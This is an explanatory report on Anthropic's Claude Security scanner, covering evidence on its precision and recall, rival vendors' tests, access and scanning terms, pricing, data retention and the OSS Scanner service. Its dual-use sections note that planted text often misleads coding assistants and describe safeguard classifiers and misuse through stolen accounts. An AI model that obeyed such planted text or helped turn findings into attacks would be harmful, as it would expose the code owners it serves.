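Anthropic has not published how many of the product's findings are correct or how many real vulnerabilities it misses, for the February preview or any later version. It has published related figures, but they don't show how accurate Claude Security is on a customer's code. Some show how well language models find flaws in a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Others come from Anthropic's own searches of open-source software, in which people check the results.

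### Precision and recall

Besides precision, the share of a tool's findings that are real, testers measure recall, the share of the real vulnerabilities in the code that the tool finds. Suppose the invented shop's code contains 40 vulnerabilities, and a scan reports 25 findings, of which 20 are real:

precision = 20 / 25 = 80%

recall = 20 / 40 = 50%

Testers often combine the two into an F1 score:

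F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The shop's scan would have an F1 score of about 62%. The formula keeps the score close to the lower of precision and recall. A tool that reported one real flaw and missed the other 39 would have perfect precision, but its F1 score would be only 5%.

Analysts soon notice low precision, but low recall is harder to detect because the flaws a scan missed don't appear in its results. A tool can often improve one while worsening the other, for example by reporting only its highest-confidence findings.

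The number of vulnerabilities found isn't enough to calculate precision or recall. Five hundred real vulnerabilities could come from 550 reports or 50,000, and the code could contain 600 vulnerabilities or 60,000. Precision also requires the number of wrong reports, and recall requires a full list of the flaws in the code. Nobody has that list for a large program in everyday use, so testers estimate recall on code with known flaws.

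According to Anthropic, language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. These percentages are a form of recall, so they don't show how many false reports the models produced. A product built on one of these models could also do better or worse than the model alone.

### The 500 vulnerabilities found with Opus 4.6

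The figure in the February launch post comes from *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days* (Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic published this study about two weeks before the post, on the day it released Opus 4.6. A 0-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about.

The researchers put Claude in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with the latest versions of open-source projects. Claude could use ordinary command-line utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, which feed a program huge amounts of random input to see what breaks, but it got no special instructions for these tools. The researchers also left out any harness, software that would have given Claude specialised help in finding flaws, to see what the model could do by itself.

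Anthropic's security researchers focused on memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. These flaws are relatively easy to confirm because they often crash the program, and standard tools can detect many of those that don't. Claude reviewed the crashes, removed duplicates and decided which mattered most. The researchers then validated each vulnerability in the first round and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, they brought in outside researchers to help. By the time they published the study, they had validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities.

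Carlini and colleagues describe three of them, all since patched:

- **Ghostscript**, which processes PDF and PostScript files. Claude tried fuzzing and then reading the code, and neither worked. It turned to the Git history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that used the same function but lacked the fix. It found one and made a file that crashed the program.
- **OpenSC**, which handles smart cards. After the same two methods had failed, Claude searched for functions that programmers often misuse. It found code that joined several pieces of text without making sure that the result would fit in the space reserved for it. Fuzzers had rarely reached this code because many conditions had to be met first.
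- **CGIF**, a library for GIF images. The code assumed that compressed data would always be smaller than the original. Claude recognised that the compression method could break this assumption in rare cases, and built an image that did so. A test suite could run every line and branch of the library and still miss the flaw, which requires a particular sequence of operations.

The study is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could find serious flaws in heavily tested software. It doesn't report precision, because Carlini and colleagues counted only the vulnerabilities that passed a process designed to keep false positives from reaching maintainers. Recall is also missing, since nobody knows how many flaws the projects contained.

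The study also differs from the product in ways that affect accuracy. In the study, Claude could run the programs and crash them, whereas the plugin's agents only read code, and the hosted product appears to do the same. A missing ownership check like the one in the invented shop causes no crash, so the study's automated checks would not detect it. The 500 finds are therefore little help in judging how well the product finds broken access control and business-logic flaws.

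Anthropic also overstated the result slightly in its launch post by saying the 500 bugs had gone undetected for decades, which was true of only some of the bugs in the study.

Outside opinion was divided at first. Some people dismissed the announcement as an advertisement, but a former vulnerability researcher quoted by Willison (2026) said the vulnerability researchers he talked to were taking it seriously. He argued that the work suits language models because there are many public examples of flaws to learn from and tools give quick feedback on each attempt.

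### Checks on Anthropic's later scans

Anthropic has since published results that include the number of findings people reviewed, so it is possible to calculate the share that were real.

| Findings checked | Reviewed | Real | Passed a stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 1,752 | 1,587 (90.6%) | 1,094 (62.4%) were confirmed as high or critical |
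| Rated high or critical, from an early OSS Scanner, October 2026 | 97 | 96 (99.0%) | 85 (87.6%) met Anthropic's disclosure criteria |
| All severities, November 2026 | 6,376 | 6,009 (94.2%) | – |

The May and November figures come from Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source projects. Six outside security firms reviewed nearly all of the May findings by reproducing each problem, which is a stronger check than reading the report.

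OSS Scanner is a free service that sends maintainers findings no person has reviewed. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers, security specialists hired to attack systems, assessed 97 of its findings from 48 projects. Eleven were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anthropic acknowledged that the scanner's reports can still overstate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions.

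These percentages are high, but they use a broad meaning of "real". On Anthropic's dashboard, true positives include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code. Anthropic calls the number of true positives only one proxy for impact and says the number of patches is more reliable, though patches take longer to appear.

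Maintainers may also judge reports more strictly than the firms do. Curl's maintainer, for example, rejected more than half of the reports he had analysed. But this is only one project, and some of the rejected reports may have described ordinary bugs.

#### Which findings people reviewed

The percentages apply to all of Claude's candidates only if the reviewed ones were typical. Help Net Security reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, warned that the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample, so the May rate may show only how good the best candidates were.

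Nearly all of the evidence in Anthropic's May figures concerned the findings that Claude considered most serious. Anthropic reported that Claude rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates high or critical, and that reviewers had checked about 28% of those. They had checked only about 150 of the 16,817 rated lower, or less than 1%.

By November, people had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates. Precision across the whole set would be 16% if every unreviewed candidate were false and 99% if they were all real. The true figure is presumably well inside that range, but narrowing it from the published numbers requires an assumption about how Anthropic chose which candidates to review.

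In May, Anthropic estimated that the search was on track to produce nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical vulnerabilities. It applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates that Claude had rated high or critical. This assumes that the 1,752 reviewed findings resembled the other 4,450. If Anthropic sent the most convincing ones for review first, the estimate is too high.

In June, security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that it was a big problem for a company to ask people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic was withholding details of unpatched flaws, which attackers could use.

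Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses his point. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the finding's details. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that they haven't changed since it was published. The hash doesn't show whether the finding is correct, and the ledger can't be used to calculate the precision of the unreviewed candidates because it leaves out most of them.

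#### How often Claude overrates severity

Claude judges whether a flaw is real more reliably than it judges how serious the flaw is. Of the 1,752 findings rated high or critical that were reviewed in May, 165 were false and another 493 were real but less severe than Claude had estimated, so more than a third of the ratings were wrong.

Echo examined 27 of the vulnerabilities that had received CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for known flaws. Claude's severity rating differed from the later rating in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of them. Claude had rated eight of the 27 critical, but only one kept that rating.

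One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal Server, which runs long sequences of tasks for other programs. Claude rated it critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would need a privileged internal credential and could affect only workflows they knew about. Similar mistakes are likely in a company's own code, where the facts needed to rate a flaw may be outside the repository. The hosted product's threat model is meant to supply those facts, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of how much it improves the ratings.

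#### What carries over to Claude Security

Claude Security's hosted scans now use Claude Mythos, so the results from Anthropic's open-source work are more relevant to the current product than to the February preview. Mozilla's results suggest that the model makes a large difference. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the two searches covered different versions and may have involved different amounts of effort.

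But these scans are not Claude Security scans. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes that service as separate from Claude Security, and the wider search counts candidates from several models before any triage. The code also differs, since most of the search's published CVE records concern memory errors in projects such as FreeRDP, Wireshark and LibreOffice, while many companies mainly write web applications in languages that prevent such errors.

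Some of the records do concern access control. Claude found a way to bypass the login completely in Rocket.Chat, a messaging server, and a permissions flaw in Gitea, which hosts code repositories. These finds show that Claude can detect the kind of mistake in the shop's order route, but not how often it does so or how often it reports one that isn't there. Visitors can filter the dashboard's figures by severity, but not by type of flaw.

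### Tests by other security companies

Four security companies have compared their own AI tools with Claude, and each found that its own tool did better. These tools compete with Claude Security, so the companies had a commercial reason to choose code, prompts and scoring rules that suited their products. The tests are still useful, especially where several companies found the same weakness or one reported a competitor's strength.

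Of the four, only Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* tests Claude Security itself. Endor Labs tested Claude without a specialised scanner around it. ProjectDiscovery tested Claude Code, the general coding agent, as did Moya in *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark*.

| Test | Claude's result | The tester's own tool |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep: Claude Security | Precision about 70% and recall about 12% (calculated from Semgrep's comparisons) | Precision 69.4%, recall 43.5% |
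| Endor Labs: Claude alone | Precision 71.8%, recall near the lowest in the test | Precision about 50% (calculated from its F1 score), recall 43.5% |
| Moya: Claude Code with one detailed security prompt | Missed about 9 in 10 of 100 real flaws | The best version caught 72% |
| ProjectDiscovery: Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Fewer real findings and more false positives than the tester's tool | Found 66 of 74 confirmed flaws |

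#### Semgrep's test of Claude Security

Semgrep compared Claude Security with its own product, Semgrep Multimodal, and with a guided prompt, which gave the same Claude model written instructions for finding flaws. Precision was about the same for all the tools. Semgrep Multimodal had a recall of 43.5% and found 3.5 times as many real flaws as the guided prompt, which implies a recall of about 12% for the prompt. Claude Security's recall was about the same as the prompt's.

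If that is right, Claude Security missed nearly nine in ten of the flaws in this test, and about three in ten of its findings were wrong. It is also doubtful that its verification stage helped, because the guided prompt was about as precise. Verification might still help with other code, or with a model that makes more mistakes to begin with.

Each real finding cost $72.55 with Claude Security, $0.77 with the guided prompt and $0.62 with Semgrep Multimodal. Claude Security therefore cost over 90 times as much per real finding as the guided prompt. The two found similar numbers of flaws, so the difference must come almost entirely from the cost of scanning.

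This is the most direct evidence about the product's accuracy, but it comes from a competitor's test on one set of code. Semgrep also ran its comparisons with Opus models, while hosted scans have used Mythos since August. Recall on a customer's own code may differ from 12%, but the result is a good reason to test the tool before relying on it.

#### Coverage and comparisons with static analysis

In tests by Semgrep, Endor Labs and Fluid Attacks, Claude missed most of the known flaws. Where the tests measured precision, around 70% of the flaws it reported were real. One likely reason it missed so many is that an agent working from a single prompt chooses where to look and may never open the file with the flaw. Semgrep says its own tool found a larger share of the flaws because it looked in more of the right places. Endor Labs' tool assesses every function before analysing the most suspicious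 ones in depth.

The plugin's map of the repository and its many researchers are supposed to prevent this. If Semgrep tested the plugin, they had no visible effect, but it may have tested the hosted version, whose internal workings Anthropic hasn't described. Moya's test was a poor match for either version. It used 200 separate code snippets, half of them harmless decoys, so a tool that can follow data across a repository had no advantage.

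Endor Labs also tested static analysis tools. The pattern-based scanners with the most false positives produced hundreds each and had a precision of about 15%. CodeQL, which can follow data flow through a program, was among the more balanced traditional tools, but none of these tools had recall above 21.1%. Claude's findings were far more likely to be real than those of the worst pattern-based scanners, but Claude probably found fewer of the real flaws than the best traditional tools did.

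ProjectDiscovery reached a more favourable conclusion after running Claude Code, its own tool Neo, and two traditional scanners, Snyk and Invicti, on three applications written by AI. Its researchers checked each of the 115 distinct findings by hand to see whether an attacker could exploit it. Both AI tools found many serious flaws that the traditional scanners missed. Neo did better than Claude Code with the same model, which ProjectDiscovery attributes to Neo's ability to test possible flaws on the running application.

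The researchers confirmed 74 of the 115 findings, but that count excludes any flaws in the three applications that all four tools missed, so dividing a tool's confirmed findings by 74 would overstate its recall. The false positives included a password check whose timing might in theory leak information and a supposed lack of protection against forged requests. Findings like these can look convincing in source code, but the attack can fail when someone tries it.

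Several models have been released since Opus 4.6, so the ProjectDiscovery results describe the product around the time of the preview better than the current one. Together, the tests don't support replacing static analysis with Claude, since each type of tool can find flaws that the other misses.

### What customers and CSIS say

Anthropic's April announcement quoted five customers who had tried the preview, all of them positive. Suha Can, DoorDash's chief security officer, said that Claude Security "surfaces deep vulnerabilities accurately". Greg Janowiak, an information security officer, said it understood the business logic behind his company's code. A third customer praised the quality of the findings from early testing, and the other two emphasised how quickly findings led to fixes.

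None of the five customers quoted gave a number of findings, false positives or missed flaws. Anthropic chose the quotes from among hundreds of organisations and published them to promote the product, so they show that some customers were satisfied but not how many. Even a customer who checked every finding could judge only what share of the findings were correct, not what share of the code's flaws the scan had missed.

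Cloudflare, which helps run and protect websites, used Mythos Preview as a partner in Project Glasswing and found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's account doesn't include the rate. Cloudflare also wasn't testing Claude Security itself.

CSIS was more cautious about the preview. It warned that a model can invent findings, can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and does not fully understand what a complex application is supposed to do. It also said that live systems are difficult to judge from source code. According to CSIS, attempts to mislead coding assistants, for example with planted text, often succeed, and many defences stop fewer than half of the sophisticated attempts.

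CSIS based this assessment on Anthropic's description of the tool and general research about language models, and did not test the tool itself. Its concern about live systems has held up well, since the Temporal flaw lost its critical rating for that reason. The evidence on invented findings is more favourable to Claude. Reviewers rejected fewer than one in ten of the findings they checked in May, although those findings were probably better than average.

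A company can measure precision on its own code by recording whether each finding is real. To estimate recall, it could scan an old version of its software that contains vulnerabilities the team has since fixed, and count how many Claude reports. The hosted product can read the Git history, so the company should use a copy of the repository without the later commits. Otherwise, Claude might find the flaws by reading the fixes.

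## Who can use it, and on what terms

When Claude Code Security launched in preview in February, Anthropic offered two ways to join, both of which required an application.

Customers on Claude's Enterprise and Team plans could request access, and those who joined would work directly with Anthropic's staff to improve the tool. Open-source maintainers could apply for free access, and Anthropic promised to speed up their applications. Both groups could apply through the same link in the launch post.

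Anthropic didn't publish its selection criteria. It gave no minimum company size, no definition of a qualifying open-source project and no number of places, though CyberScoop reported that only a limited number of customers would get access at first. Anthropic also didn't state in the launch post what Enterprise and Team customers would pay.

Anthropic says the hundreds of organisations that tested the preview were "of all sizes". It has never said how many of the testers were maintainers or how many people applied, so we don't know how many projects the free route admitted.

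### Whose code users may scan

According to CyberScoop, the sign-up terms limited testers to scanning code that their company owned and held all necessary rights to. The terms excluded code owned by or licensed from third parties, as well as open-source projects.

Read literally, these terms excluded many of the open-source maintainers Anthropic was encouraging to apply. In many open-source projects, each contributor keeps the copyright in their own code and licenses it to everyone else, so the maintainer owns only part of the project. Anthropic may have given maintainers different terms, but it didn't publish any.

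The hosted product still has almost the same rule. Anthropic now bars customers from scanning open-source projects "other than those included in your company's codebase(s)". This exception seems to let the invented shop scan an open-source payment library it has copied into its own program. The shop apparently couldn't scan the library's public repository to decide whether to adopt the library. A consultant scanning a client's code would also seem to break the rule, because the consultant's company doesn't own that code.

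The plugin's rule is looser. Anthropic tells users to scan only code that they own or have permission to test, so the consultant could use the plugin with the client's consent, and a maintainer could use it on their own project.

### Why Anthropic limited the preview

In the launch post, Anthropic said it was starting with a limited preview to refine the tool with its users and make sure they deployed it responsibly. The concern about responsible use comes from the tool's dual use, since a report can show attackers as well as defenders where an ownership check is missing.

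The danger depends partly on who can read the code. A company scanning its private code has a head start on attackers, because outsiders usually can't see the files. Open-source maintainers don't, because an attacker can scan the same public files on the same day. A single flaw in their code may also affect thousands of systems. This is a good reason to stop customers from scanning other people's open-source projects and to give maintainers early access, although Anthropic didn't give this reason explicitly.

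Limiting the preview probably did little to keep attackers from using the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. They could already try Opus 4.6 directly, though without the convenience of Claude Security. Neither the 500 vulnerabilities Anthropic found in open-source code nor the guided prompt in Semgrep's later test had depended on that tool.

Anthropic's later restrictions applied to the models. Opus 4.7, which ran the scans from April, had safeguards designed to detect and block requests suggesting high-risk or prohibited cybersecurity work. Organisations with a legitimate need for such work could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards for vetted members. Anthropic kept the stronger Mythos Preview out of Claude Security. According to CRN's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security*, only participants in Project Glasswing could use that model.

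### Findings without access to the model

In August, Anthropic moved Claude Security's scans to Mythos 5. Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when someone has direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm. It said the risk is "much lower" when users receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. Anthropic is taking the same approach with other companies' security products, which will run Mythos in the background and return only the results.

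The argument is sound but limited. A person with direct access to Mythos could ask it to turn a flaw into a working attack, adapt the attack to a particular company and keep trying until it succeeded. Claude Security doesn't let customers do any of this. The restriction matters because Anthropic warned in April that the next generation of models would be particularly effective at exploiting flaws on their own.

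But a finding is also useful to an attacker, because it shows how to exploit the flaw. How much more help an attacker needs depends on the type of flaw.

Suppose the invented shop's developers had published their order system as open source, and thousands of other shops used it. An attacker who read the finding on the missing ownership check could exploit it by logging in and changing the number in the address bar, without needing Mythos to write anything. By contrast, turning a memory error into control of a server can take a specialist a long time, so withholding the model's help would hinder an attacker much more.

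Anthropic's published setup steps would do little to stop an attacker from scanning someone else's code. Customers connect a repository through Anthropic's GitHub app or with an access token, which shows that they have access to it, but anyone can copy a public project into their own repository. Anthropic doesn't describe a check on who owns the code, though it may have one that it keeps private. The published protection is a contract with an Enterprise customer.

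Customers can also influence the scan indirectly through the threat model. A dishonest customer could use it to steer the scan toward the parts of a program they wanted to attack, though they would still receive the results as findings.

Returning findings instead of model access does not protect customers whose accounts are stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attempted misuse of AI models has involved stolen enterprise credentials. Someone who got into a Claude Security account could read a list of unfixed flaws in the victim's software, with an explanation of how to exploit each one.

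Anthropic's August argument therefore supports letting known organisations scan their own code with Mythos, but it would less strongly support opening the same scans to anyone who can pay. Anthropic has published no figures on attempted misuse of Claude Security, so outsiders can't check how large the reduction in risk has been.

The plugin needs a different kind of protection because its users access the model directly in their own Claude Code session. When someone scans with a Fable model, safety classifiers (programs that look for risky requests) can flag part of the work. Anthropic says Claude Code then normally reruns the flagged request on an Opus model. On some outside cloud services, the request can be refused instead, so a legitimate scan may stop partway.

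### Who has access now

Anthropic opened the hosted product to all Enterprise customers on 30 April. It said access for Team customers and subscribers to Max, a plan for individuals, was "coming soon".

Team customers still can't use the hosted product. In early December, Anthropic listed it as a beta for Enterprise plans only, and the plugin's documentation describes it the same way. Team customers could apply for the February preview, so they now have less access than they did at launch. Anthropic hasn't explained the delay or set a new date. The move to Mythos may have made Anthropic more cautious about smaller customers, but that is a guess.

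Besides the organisation's Enterprise plan, each user needs a seat that includes Claude Code, and an owner with such a seat must turn on Claude Security for the organisation. If the organisation has set up custom roles, a user's role must include both Claude Code and Claude Security. A general setting that grants every finished feature doesn't cover Claude Security while it is in beta.

Anthropic offers the plugin in beta to all Claude Code users, including Team, Max and Pro subscribers. Users need a paid plan, access to Anthropic's API or an account with a supported provider such as Amazon Bedrock. Pro users also have to turn on a setting called dynamic workflows. The plugin can't scan with Mythos and doesn't include the hosted product's continuous monitoring.

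Some companies may get similar capabilities through security products they already use. In April, Anthropic said CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz were building Opus 4.7 into their tools. In August, it said it was working with its partners to add Mythos 5. The terms for those products depend on the vendor.

### What it costs

Anthropic charges hosted customers for the tokens they use and adds no platform fee. Billed usage includes scanning, writing the threat model, chatting with Claude about a project and checking whether fixes worked.

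Continuous scanning makes the monthly cost hard to predict, because Claude decides when to scan based on what developers have changed. A month with few code changes should cost less than one in which the team rewrites its login system. Customers can set a separate spending limit for Claude Security and see each project's cost by day.

Anthropic retired the earlier version in November and moved its projects to the new one. Projects with an active scan schedule normally started continuous monitoring automatically within a day or two of the move, using tokens that customers pay for. Projects without a schedule were paused. A team that had forgotten about an old monthly scan could therefore be paying for continuous scans until someone pauses them.

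Anthropic is giving eligible Enterprise organisations up to $25,000 in credits a month for two months to encourage them to try the October version. It applies the credits automatically, before drawing on a customer's committed spending. Unused credits expire at the end of each month.

The offer closes on 31 December 2026, but many customers will run out of credits earlier. Their two months began on a fixed date, whether or not they used the product:

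| When the organisation got Claude Enterprise | First month of credits | Second month of credits |
|---|---|---|
| On or before 21 October | 21 October to 21 November | 21 November to 21 December |
| 20 November | 20 November to 20 December | 20 December to 31 December |
| 5 December | 5 December to 31 December | None |

For the first group, scans that are free on 20 December will cost the full token price the next day. Continuous monitoring continues after the credits run out, so those customers have good reason to check their spending limit beforehand.

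Plugin scans count towards the user's Claude Code allowance or API bill. If a team runs the plugin through GitHub Actions, the scans count towards the account whose credential the job uses. A paid Claude plan can't run that job, so the team needs API access or an outside provider.

### Data retention and encryption

Some companies, especially in regulated industries, require zero data retention, which means the AI provider doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers after processing them.

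The hosted product doesn't offer this. Anthropic says it may retain data where the law requires or to address violations of its usage policy. The product also doesn't work with customer-managed encryption keys, and turning them on disables Claude Security for the whole organisation.

This may be partly because Claude Security has to store findings, threat models and the history of each fix, which it couldn't do under zero retention. Anthropic also believes that zero retention conflicts with catching misuse of its strongest models, because stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour.

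In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to resolve this conflict. The system uses cloud storage that the customer controls to hold the data needed to detect misuse. Anthropic planned to phase it in from the autumn and named Claude Code and Claude Enterprise among the supported products, but not Claude Security. The answer on Claude Security's help page about zero data retention is still "No".

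Anthropic directs companies with this requirement to the plugin. The model that reads the code runs on a provider's servers, although Anthropic says on its product page that the plugin keeps "all code inside your environment". In the plugin's instructions for scanning from a terminal, Anthropic refers to "the provider that receives your code". A company therefore needs a suitable retention agreement with Anthropic or whichever cloud provider it uses.

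### OSS Scanner for open-source projects

In February, Anthropic offered open-source maintainers free, expedited access to the hosted product, but neither the April announcement nor the current help page mentions that offer or any separate route for maintainers. Since 8 October, Anthropic has instead offered them OSS Scanner, which uses Anthropic's strongest models to scan enrolled projects.

#### Which projects qualify

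Anthropic uses criteria similar to those of OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software. OSS-Fuzz accepts established projects that are critical to infrastructure and users' security, and considers each request individually. Two important factors are whether the software handles data from strangers and how many people or other projects depend on it. An image library that browsers use to open files from any website would rate highly on both.

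Anthropic also considers a project's age, how often its developers update it, its licence and its popularity on GitHub. Another factor is its criticality score, the Open Source Security Foundation's measure of a project's importance. New projects don't usually qualify, and neither do most forks, which are separate projects that start as copies of another.

Applicants can learn much more from these rules than from the February post, but many small projects don't qualify. The maintainer of a new library can still run the plugin at their own expense.

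#### Enrolling and receiving reports

A core maintainer applies by opening a pull request that adds the project to OSS Scanner's GitHub repository. If it isn't obvious why the project matters to security, Anthropic encourages applicants to explain in a short sentence.

After the first scan, the maintainers receive a bundle of reports by email. According to Pogorelec, each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and suggests a fix when one is available. Later scans look for flaws in new code and older flaws that earlier scans missed. How often these scans run depends on demand for the service and how widely people use the project.

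Maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs might be malicious, how to rate severity and what kind of patch would help. This guidance serves some of the same purposes as a threat model in Claude Security. If the order system were open source, its maintainers could explain that each order is private to one customer and that attackers can choose the order number.

Sending the reports without human review gets around Anthropic's shortage of reviewers, but the maintainers then have to find the mistakes. There may be few of these, since nearly all the serious findings in the early test were genuine. Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who said Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because engineers can verify them right away.

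A volunteer working alone may find the same reports much harder to handle than a major encryption project like OpenSSL does. Anthropic recognises this and aims the service at projects that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws.

#### Deadlines and opting out

OSS Scanner's unreviewed findings carry no mandatory 90-day disclosure deadline, so maintainers can take longer to investigate a doubtful report.

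If Anthropic later validates the finding through its usual disclosure process, a 90-day deadline may start when it tells the maintainers about the validation. The time since the original email doesn't count. Anthropic's general policy sets shorter targets for flaws reported from January 2027, but the October rules for OSS Scanner don't make clear whether those targets will apply to findings Anthropic validates after that date.

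Projects can pause OSS Scanner's automated reports or leave the service. Anthropic can still look for flaws in the code of a project that leaves, and the project goes back to receiving reports under Anthropic's usual process, which doesn't require enrolment. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects.

The main difference from the February offer is that Anthropic runs OSS Scanner and sends maintainers the results, whereas maintainers in the preview would have used the tool themselves.

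| | February offer to maintainers | OSS Scanner | Claude Security in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Maintainers whom Anthropic selected on unpublished criteria | Established projects that matter to security | Claude Enterprise customers |
| How to join | An application form | A pull request from a core maintainer | An owner turns it on |
| Where results appear | A dashboard | Email | A dashboard, with an API and other connections |
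| Help with fixes | Suggested patches to review and approve | A suggested fix when available | Guidance and a Claude Code session for each fix |
| Price | Free | Free | Token cost |

### The Defender Advantage Fund

In August, Anthropic also announced the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers. Its grants will support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and fixes in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack no longer work.

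TNW (2026) described the fund as a response to the "real bottleneck", which was that patching hadn't kept pace with the number of flaws Anthropic's models were finding. The credits could help pay for Claude to draft and test patches but, unlike cash, they can't pay volunteers to review them. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations through Project Glasswing.

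Most maintainers won't deal with the fund themselves. Anthropic is starting with a small number of large pilot grants, so a project is more likely to benefit through an organisation that offers to help fix its code.
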